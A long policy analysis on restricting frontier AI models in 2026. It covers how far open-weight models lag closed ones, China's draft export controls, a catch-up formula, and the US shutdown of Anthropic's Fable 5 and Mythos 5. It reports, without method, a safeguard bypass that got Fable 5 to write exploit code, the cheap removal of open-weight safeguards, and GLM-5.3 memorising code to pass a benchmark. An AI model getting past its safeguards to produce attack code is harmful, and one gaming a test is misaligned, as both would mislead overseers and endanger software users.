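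Published weights are the more serious problem for a restricted regime because they give dangerous abilities to people no government has vetted. The chairmen report that in September an American developer tested the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. The developer found that the model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can strip out the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. So even if Mythos Preview's weights never leaked, restricting it gave defenders only a few months before others had something similar.

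The committees recommend banning Chinese models from federal systems and contracts. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that they also want a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. These measures might well reduce American dependence on China, and Cursor has already told the committees it will look into phasing out Chinese models. But the programme would make nonproliferation harder, because it would presumably use distillation to put some of the frontier models' abilities into files that anyone could download, including the non-members a regime was meant to exclude.

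### China's draft export controls

Only the Chinese government is well placed to stop Chinese companies from publishing strong models, and until recently it had little reason to. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argues that openness helps Chinese developers stay near the frontier despite their shortage of chips, because wide use leads to improvements, which lead to more use. By March 2026, people had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) says that published models also give Chinese chipmakers something to optimise their hardware for.

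Cheung and Wang think Beijing is moving towards a tiered system in which companies could publish basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. On 16 October the government took a step in that direction with a draft list of export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The list would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

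Other powerful models would need an export licence if they were trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Chinese regulators define important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger, for example, national security or economic stability. The controls would cover weights and source code. dpa-AFX's *China Proposes Export Controls On 23 AI Technologies Amid U.S. Tech Rivalry* (2026) explains that they would also cover running a restricted model on servers abroad, but that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

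The draft makes a large exception for open-source technology. Anything already public is exempt, and other exports involving open-source AI would get simplified treatment, such as automatic licences, so as written the draft wouldn't stop Moonshot or DeepSeek from publishing weights. But a new model isn't public until its developer publishes it, so a licence requirement, even an automatic one, might give officials a chance to refuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials have required exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies since the day the draft came out, which they hadn't done with any earlier revision of the list.

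The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse, including attacks on critical infrastructure, and to keep AI under human control. American officials give much the same reasons for their own restrictions. Chinese companies may also restrict access for commercial reasons. The leading ones are losing a lot of money, and some new licences already require large users to negotiate terms. If Beijing decided to hold back its best models, the size threshold would soon cover many of them. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max already exceed it, and in September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

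## How long does a restricted lead last?

Neither chip controls nor secrecy shuts outsiders out permanently, so a restricted regime would mainly give its members a temporary lead. Researchers measure this lead as a lag, the time one group takes to match a capability another group already has. Most compare the best closed models with the best open-weight ones. This comparison is relevant to a restricted regime because any non-member can get a model once its developer publishes the weights.

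### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared them using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The gap averaged 8 ECI points, about the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. In an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months.

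The word "significantly" matters because ECI scores are uncertain. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on randomly resampled test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so by the stricter test Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. The lag then grew by one day each day until a better open model came out.

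Epoch AI's average lag of seven months for Chinese models is longer than the lag for open-weight models, partly because the open-weight group used to include strong American models. When Meta published Llama 3.1 in July 2024, the largest version scored about the same as GPT-4o, which was then two months old.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, has found somewhat longer lags. In May, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). In July, it found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

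Several groups have also measured hacking ability separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* describes two kinds of test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. The other test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI is less confident in the network result because it has fewer tests of that kind.

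Kimi K3 did better on the same network a few weeks later. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. But on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

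Z.ai then released GLM-5.3 in August, after training it to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one cyber benchmark but trailed both on ExploitBench, so whether a lag appears depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which combines many such tests, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports a similar figure from Lyptus Research, based on 291 tasks.

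| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Best open-weight models, many benchmarks | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best open-weight models, many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, 2025 models | Open-weight models, cyber | 6–10 months |
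| UK AISI, 2026 models | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4–7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Open-weight models, cyber | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Judging photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 months |

These numbers show no clear trend. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew by a month while UK AISI's estimate of the cyber lag shrank, and the methods differ too much to compare a four-month estimate with a seven-month one.

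Memorized code can also inflate benchmark scores. When the security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code, the model's memory of the original code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Closed models also rely on memory in this way, so it may not distort the measured lag between open and closed models much. But it makes the scores of both a poorer guide to how they would do on unfamiliar software.

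### The gap to unreleased models

Epoch AI thinks its four-month figure probably understates the true gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. The leading companies also don't always release their best models, and Epoch AI can only score a model that enough people have tested.

Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and an outsider matches it in September. Measured from release, the lag is four months, but the outsider was really eight months behind. If the company never releases the model, the comparison leaves it out. A regime that cut off outside access would therefore make its own lead hard to measure. Outsiders might seem to be catching up when they had only matched the last model the members made public.

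Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found the model around seven months ahead of the trend. A comparison of generally available models would have missed that jump.

Z.ai nearly matched Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks within months. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 for Mythos Preview. By then Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5. Outsiders also hold models back, but usually not for long. Z.ai, for example, planned to delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards.

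### Firefox for a thousand dollars

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested what someone could do with GLM-5.3's weights. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in Firefox, the change appears in the public code before most users receive the update. Anyone who understands the change can work out what the flaw was and attack people who still have the old version.

Epoch AI gave the open model GLM 5.3 a version of Firefox and the public code changes made since its release. Working alone, the model identified the security fixes and built an attack that could read files on a victim's computer when the victim opened a web page. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that it succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours and about $1,000 each time. Every attack also relied on the same unpublished flaw, which the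 model rediscovered each time. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after Epoch AI spent about $100,000.

The experiment shows that within about two months of publication, anyone with the weights and $1,000 could get attacks that used to take rare expertise, and no company could monitor them or close their account. It doesn't measure a lag, because it doesn't establish when a closed model could first have done the same. The Chrome result suggests that these capabilities spread unevenly, since the same model worked cheaply and reliably against one browser but was useless against another.

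Capabilities also get cheaper as they spread. A long run on UK AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though V4 Pro didn't get as far. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Controls on data-centre chips can't stop people from running these models.

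### Why the leaders can stay ahead anyway

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that more efficient training helps both the leaders and everyone behind them. It distinguishes an access effect, which lets more developers afford a given capability, from a performance effect, which lets each developer get more out of the compute it already has.

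Suppose a leader can afford 100 units of compute and an outsider can afford 2. A dangerous capability takes 6 units, so only the leader has it. Then a new method cuts every compute requirement by two-thirds. The dangerous capability now takes 2 units, so the outsider can have it too. But the leader still has fifty times as much compute, and its 100 units now do the work of 300, which may be enough for something nobody has done before.

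On this account, the biggest developers will usually encounter a new dangerous capability first, some time before others reach it. Pilz, Heim and Brown want those developers to test for such capabilities and share what they learn, and they want governments to prepare for the capabilities to become widely available. The leader can still lose its advantage on a particular task if extra compute stops improving performance, for example when a cheaper model also answers every question on a test correctly.

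### A formula for catching up

A little algebra turns the access effect into a rough forecast. Suppose a member trains a model with an amount of compute C, and better methods divide the amount needed for the same capability by r each year. After t years, the capability needs only C/rᵗ. A non-member that has C/k can afford it once rᵗ equals k, which happens after

t = ln(k) / ln(r) years.

If the non-member has a fiftieth of the original compute and r is 3, this gives 3.91/1.10, or about 3.6 years. If r is 10, it gives only 1.7 years.

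| Yearly improvement (r) | With half the compute | With a sixteenth | With a fiftieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 2.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 1.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 60 | 2 months | 8 months | 11 months |

Halving a non-member's compute adds the same delay however much it had to begin with, about 7.6 months if r is 3. This is rather discouraging for chip controls, because a government that has already cut a rival's compute to a sixteenth of its original level must remove half of what remains to gain another seven or eight months, and the remaining chips are probably the hardest to find.

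The answer depends heavily on r, which nobody knows very well. The usual figure of about 3 comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the compute needed for a given result halved every eight months. That is a factor of 2.83 a year, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60.

One way to estimate r is to find a later model that matches an earlier one with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this method and gets a very wide range of estimates. The results can depend on a few pairs of models, and pairs released close together produce absurd annual rates. If a model needed five times less compute than one released a month earlier, the same rate over a year would be a 5¹²-fold saving, or about 244 million-fold.

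The value of r may not be the same for every developer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that two changes could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from an older design to transformers, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text used to train it. Both help large models more than small ones, so a non-member with very few chips would improve more slowly than the formula assumes. I expect this to matter more for a university than for Moonshot or DeepSeek, whose training runs are already very large.

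Falling hardware prices help non-members too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. For a non-member short of money, that raises the yearly improvement from 3 times to 3.9 times and cuts the 3.6 years to 2.9. A non-member that can't buy new chips at any price wouldn't get this benefit.

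### Why real lags are so much shorter

The Institute for Progress estimates that China has about a sixteenth as much training compute as the United States. With r at 3, the formula gives a lag of two and a half years, but most measured lags are between four and eight months.

Much of the difference arises because the formula holds the non-member's compute fixed. Everyone's compute has been growing, so a sixteenth of what the leader has today is much more than a sixteenth of what it had two years ago. If both sides' compute grows by a factor g each year, the lag becomes ln(k)/ln(rg). The compute behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. With k = 16, r = 3 and g = 4.1, the lag is 13 months, which is also the lead the Institute for Progress would expect.

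That leaves about half of the 13 months unexplained. Epoch AI's data include GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and used perhaps 6.6×10²⁵ FLOP, and Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later and used about an eleventh of the compute. Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5. For ordinary progress to explain this, r would have to be about 170. The compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative, but even if it were a third as large, r would have to be about 17.

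Followers probably improve faster than r suggests because they learn from the leaders through distillation, hiring and published methods. Some are also simply good at the work. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* gives this as the simplest explanation for the progress of Z.ai, whose line of models goes back to 2021. If followers train harder for public benchmarks than leaders do, their scores overstate how much they have caught up.

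A strict regime could therefore get a longer lead than today's. If it stopped distillation and leaks but outsiders' compute kept growing, the lag might approach 13 months. If it also froze their compute at a sixteenth of the leader's, it might keep a given capability from them for two and a half years. Both figures assume that r stays near 3, but AI may well raise it, because AI models can increasingly do the research and engineering that produce better training methods. Barnett thinks governments would probably have to restrict research as well to restrain AI for more than a few months. A regime that lets its members keep advancing would instead fund the research that makes old capabilities cheaper, and it would have to rely on those members to keep the results secret.

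### What a few months are worth

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, thinks a temporary lead is valuable if people use it to prepare. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argues that preventing the capability's spread permanently would require increasingly intrusive controls, because achieving it would take less and less computing power. She would rather accept that it will spread and use the buffer to build defences. UK AISI takes a similar view of the cyber lag, which it calls "preparation time".

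In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more critical of restrictions. They argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce and leaves society brittle, because a single leak can defeat it. They add that it concentrates AI in a few companies, whose mistakes then affect everyone. They prefer resilience, strengthening defences so that society can cope whichever model an attacker uses. For instance, an email filter can catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them.

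Mozilla's experience supports the case for preparation. With early access to Mythos Preview, it found and patched 271 flaws in Firefox, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that April, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders benefit in the long run, because attackers gain less from spending months looking for one bug that everyone else has missed when bugs are easy for everybody to find.

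Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees, provided defenders can write fixes and get them to users quickly. That condition is hard to meet. Six months after Mozilla's big clean-up, GLM-5.3 broke into Firefox by exploiting the short wait between a fix and its delivery. Mozilla can update most copies of its browser within days, but many factories and hospitals run equipment that nobody has updated for years. In *a year to fix security*, jyn warns that just about anyone can now run a smaller version of GLM-5.3 day and night, with hardly any human involvement in the attacks.

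Restrictions can also waste the lead they protect by keeping the best models from defenders. Saxe complains in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most defenders couldn't use Anthropic's best model while attackers could freely download one nearly as good. Giving more defenders access would help, but it would also give distillers and thieves more chances to copy the model, so the members would have to accept a shorter lead to make it more useful.

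The main objection to relying on resilience is that some capabilities may favour attackers even after everyone has had time to prepare. A software company can fix a flaw by sending one update to millions of people, which isn't possible for the human immune system. If AI helped someone make a new pathogen, a vaccine would take months to develop and longer to distribute, and the attacker would need to succeed only once. Defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting outbreaks early would still help, but they take years to build and wouldn't catch everything. Barnett also worries about models that could automate the research needed to build a dangerous successor. He thinks releasing such a model would be almost impossible to reverse, and he wants governments to act well before the point of no return because nobody may recognise it in advance.

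A lead therefore needs to last long enough to put the slowest important defence in place. Four to eight months is plenty of time to patch a browser, but not to replace old hospital equipment or build a vaccine industry that can respond within weeks. Outsiders also need to know what is coming. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview when it withheld the model, so software companies and governments could start preparing. If a developer kept such a model secret, its lead would be just as long, but the people who had to defend themselves wouldn't know to use that time to prepare.

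## What happened when the United States restricted models in 2026?

At the start of 2026, American developers mostly decided for themselves who could use their models. By the end of June, the government was approving some customers one at a time. But the year's first big restriction came from a developer, Anthropic, which announced Mythos Preview in early April and gave access only to organisations it had chosen.

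### Anthropic picks its own partners

Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic started a programme called Project Glasswing so that the people who maintain important software could use the model before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, all American: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

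By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June the company announced about 150 more partners, based in over 15 countries and including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. They also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements but didn't have to be American.

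Anthropic didn't intend to keep the group this small. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the best cyber tools. It also said nobody had yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards it evidently considered strong enough. It had doubled the staff working on them in the month before the launch.

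### A voluntary order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models the framework covered, using classified tests of the models' hacking ability.

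A developer could then give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. Under the order's wording, this access comes before even a limited release, although many summaries describe it as 30 days before public release.

The order also forbids using the framework to require a licence for developing or releasing AI models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, secured that approach because he feared licensing would serve the biggest companies. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the government had reportedly considered a 90-day period until lobbying reduced it.

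The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that developers can refuse to take part in a voluntary scheme, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. But the government used compulsion ten days after Trump signed the order, without waiting to see whether developers would volunteer.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Later that week, Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a way past the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the next 24 hours as a scramble in which officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

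At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign person in the United States. Foreign persons included people working in the country on temporary visas, but not permanent residents. Within hours, Anthropic had switched off both models everywhere, though its older models stayed available.

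Anthropic couldn't block only foreign nationals because it couldn't tell which users they were. Suppose an American bank has built Fable into a program its staff use. Anthropic sees requests from the bank's account, but it can't see whether the person typing is a citizen in Ohio, a programmer on a visa at the next desk, or a contractor in India. Some requests come from automated agents, with nobody typing. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to trace every tool that might call the models, including any that switched to the newest model automatically. A company could hardly do that on a Friday evening, though it could over several months.

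The shutdown therefore affected Americans as much as foreigners. One American customer, Legion LegalTech, told a court that losing access was making its business less viable. Cyber defenders also lost a tool that Anthropic had released partly for them.

### What did Amazon find?

Sacks and Anthropic gave very different accounts of the danger. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that people could get round Fable's safeguards and make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model because it put its consumer product ahead of safety. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's account that the technique found only a few minor flaws.

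Anthropic later described its own tests of the findings in Amazon's report. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

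If those tests are right, cutting foreigners off from Fable did little to keep this ability from them, since a Chinese model already had it. But the tests don't show whether someone who got past the safeguards to find easy flaws could also have found harder ones that weaker models could not. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos's special abilities. The government published no evidence to the contrary, and Anthropic said on the day of the order that it had received only verbal evidence.

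An administration official gave Axios another reason for the order, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. That would explain a short ban even if Amazon's finding was minor, because the government would have been using the time to prepare for models like this one.

Politics may also have played a part. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the June order. But Rasser points out that the process was bad even if the government's technical case was good. Amazon invests in Anthropic, rents it computing power and competes with it, and no independent body had publicly checked Amazon's claim before the government acted.

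Anthropic's broader objection was to the standard for withdrawing a model. No developer can make safeguards that nobody will ever bypass, so the company argued that if one narrow bypass were enough, developers would have to stop releasing frontier models.

### Is using a model an export?

American export law covers technology as well as goods. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer there, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. The Commerce Department can also require a single company to get a licence by sending it a letter, without first publishing a rule or asking for comments. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

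It is hard to say whether someone who sends Fable a question receives any technology. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts it, because the user sees only an answer, never the weights or the source code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to technology doesn't count as releasing it.

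The government has a few possible replies:

- Users could distil the model, so giving them access might amount to giving them the technology. But people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program with enough work, and the deemed-export rule leaves finished programs out.
- Some answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as instructions for a cyberattack. Rozenshtein thinks this is arguable, but Commerce's letter restricted the two models and didn't mention particular answers.
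- Weights fit the law much better. A foreign employee who handles them probably does receive technology, though an ordinary customer never touches them.

Commerce's choice of rule was also strange. According to the Harvard Law Review, the letter cited a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreigners of every nationality. And in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

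Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute gave the government this power and that Congress must clearly authorise a decision of such importance. The Supreme Court had relied on similar reasoning in February when it struck down Trump's emergency tariffs. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Rasser still described the legal question as unsettled in late July.

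The critics seem to have the better argument about ordinary users, and the government seems to have the better one about employees with access to the weights. But the doubts made no practical difference in June, because Anthropic obeyed the order the same evening despite disagreeing with it, long before any judge could have ruled on it.

### How the models came back

The first exemption came on 26 June, when the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Four days later Lutnick lifted the controls completely.

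In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming work more often. Government testers examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong. Their assessment makes it harder to believe the original safeguards were bad enough to justify a worldwide shutdown.

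The government also got promises that would outlast the order. In a letter quoted by The Indian Express (2026), Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with officials on the release of future models. Anthropic separately offered officials early access to new models, help from its staff, and computing power for government research. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) points out that Commerce can cut off access again whenever it thinks it should.

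### GPT-5.6 and the autumn releases

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone in June, but two White House offices asked it to begin with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 companies got the model on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The government approved a broad launch on 8 July.

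OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but was clearly unhappy about it. Altman announced the limited launch as "bad news", and the company said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the June order worked as a threat, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to a company that refused a request. The Center is a liberal think tank that often criticizes Trump, but the timing makes its argument plausible. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since it had shown officials its plans before the launch.

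By autumn, limited first releases had become fairly normal:

| Model | Who got it first | Who came next |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | About 50 organisations chosen by Anthropic | About 150 more organisations, announced in June |
| GPT-5.6, June | About 20 companies known to the government | Everyone, after government approval in July |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Some cybersecurity customers | Paying customers, except on the cheapest plan |
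| Gemini 4 Argon, September | Vetted cybersecurity organisations | Paying developers and Google AI Ultra subscribers |

OpenAI said it started Astra's rollout slowly for safety reasons. Two other OpenAI models had been involved in a security breach at the AI platform Hugging Face over the summer, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Google released its model through a programme called Fairwind. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, Google vets each organisation, admits only approved teams within it, and forbids partners to share or resell their access.

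This sort of vetting is much easier than what the June order demanded. A developer can examine 20 or 200 organisations and make each one responsible for its own staff, but it can't check the nationality of hundreds of millions of people. However, such vetting gives very few defenders access. Anthropic's hundreds of thousands of defenders would be more than a thousand times as many as Glasswing admitted, and at that scale a developer would probably have to check them automatically or quite superficially.

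### The unpublished framework

The government reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but refused to publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two criticisms aren't independent.

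Some secrecy is reasonable, because if officials published their hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn something from them. But Tech Policy Press suggests that the government could keep the tests classified and still publish a threshold for computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether they faced a review. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the government influenced OpenAI's and Google's autumn schedules.

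Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines a president who gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other party's. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but if it did, the public would have no list of trusted partners to check.

The government deliberately left another large gap in the framework. It doesn't cover open models, and it relies on cooperation from developers, which Washington can't expect from Chinese ones. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the AI lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). American customers could therefore have to wait for an American model while a slightly weaker Chinese one was already free to download.

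### Which allies had access?

The restrictions hurt US allies in June. Early that month, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos. When the US order came, the company told ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, that the offer no longer stood. Two American companies, Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview throughout, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

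Lutnick's letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so Anthropic seems to have decided for itself who could keep the preview, and it didn't explain how it chose. A company that faces penalties for letting in the wrong person has reason to exclude more people than the law requires, and an American security firm was a safer choice than a European agency.

The 26 June exemption covered only American organisations, so it didn't help allies either. The EU was still negotiating for access to Mythos after the controls ended. In the meantime, its defenders had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Anthropic said it was working with the government to bring back its international partners, but progress may have been slow. *How to Use Claude Mythos* (2026), an unofficial guide from mythos.one, reports that as of September only American organisations could get the next version, Mythos 5.1.

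Allied governments wanted a more predictable arrangement. In June, the G7, a group of seven large democracies, discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give certain countries access to the most capable models. The United Arab Emirates, which isn't a G7 member, also wanted a say in the rules. Its assistant foreign minister for advanced technology, Omran Sharaf, told Axios that partners should help develop shared standards instead of having controls imposed on them.

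None of the American measures set up a list of trusted powers. The executive order does not define "trusted partner", and the June order treated a British cyber defender the same as a Russian one. Chatham House argues that shutting out allied safety institutes made the United States less prepared for a crisis, because it lost their evidence and cooperation.

### Development carried on

Chatham House also points out that restricting a model just before release doesn't slow frontier development. By November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had released models stronger than the ones the government had delayed in June.

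The ban on Anthropic's foreign staff could have slowed development if Commerce hadn't exempted them for Mythos 5 after two weeks. Rozenshtein notes that the ban might have shut out the researchers needed to fix the safeguards, and that a permanent rule would make it very hard for American companies to recruit abroad.

In December the government tried to influence research itself. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with it. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found, and they say these pose no immediate threat to the public.

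Anthropic and OpenAI responded on 5 December with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they didn't announce a pause in the research. The government had only asked this time, and its request concerned one field of research, not the training of frontier models. Still, the request went further into the companies' internal work than anything the government had publicly asked for in June.

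## Do capabilities keep growing inside when outside access is cut?

A developer needs computing power, researchers and money to build a better model. It also learns from its users and increasingly uses its existing models for part of the work. A ban on release immediately cuts off the users, and the company eventually loses most of its money as a result. But it can still use its own models, and it has more chips for research because it no longer serves users.

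Whether capabilities keep growing depends largely on how much of the research the models can do and how long the developer can pay its bills without selling access to them. Anthropic disclosed an unusual amount about both in the autumn of 2026, when it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Most of the good evidence therefore concerns one company, and OpenAI or Google could be quite different.

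### How a model helps build its successor

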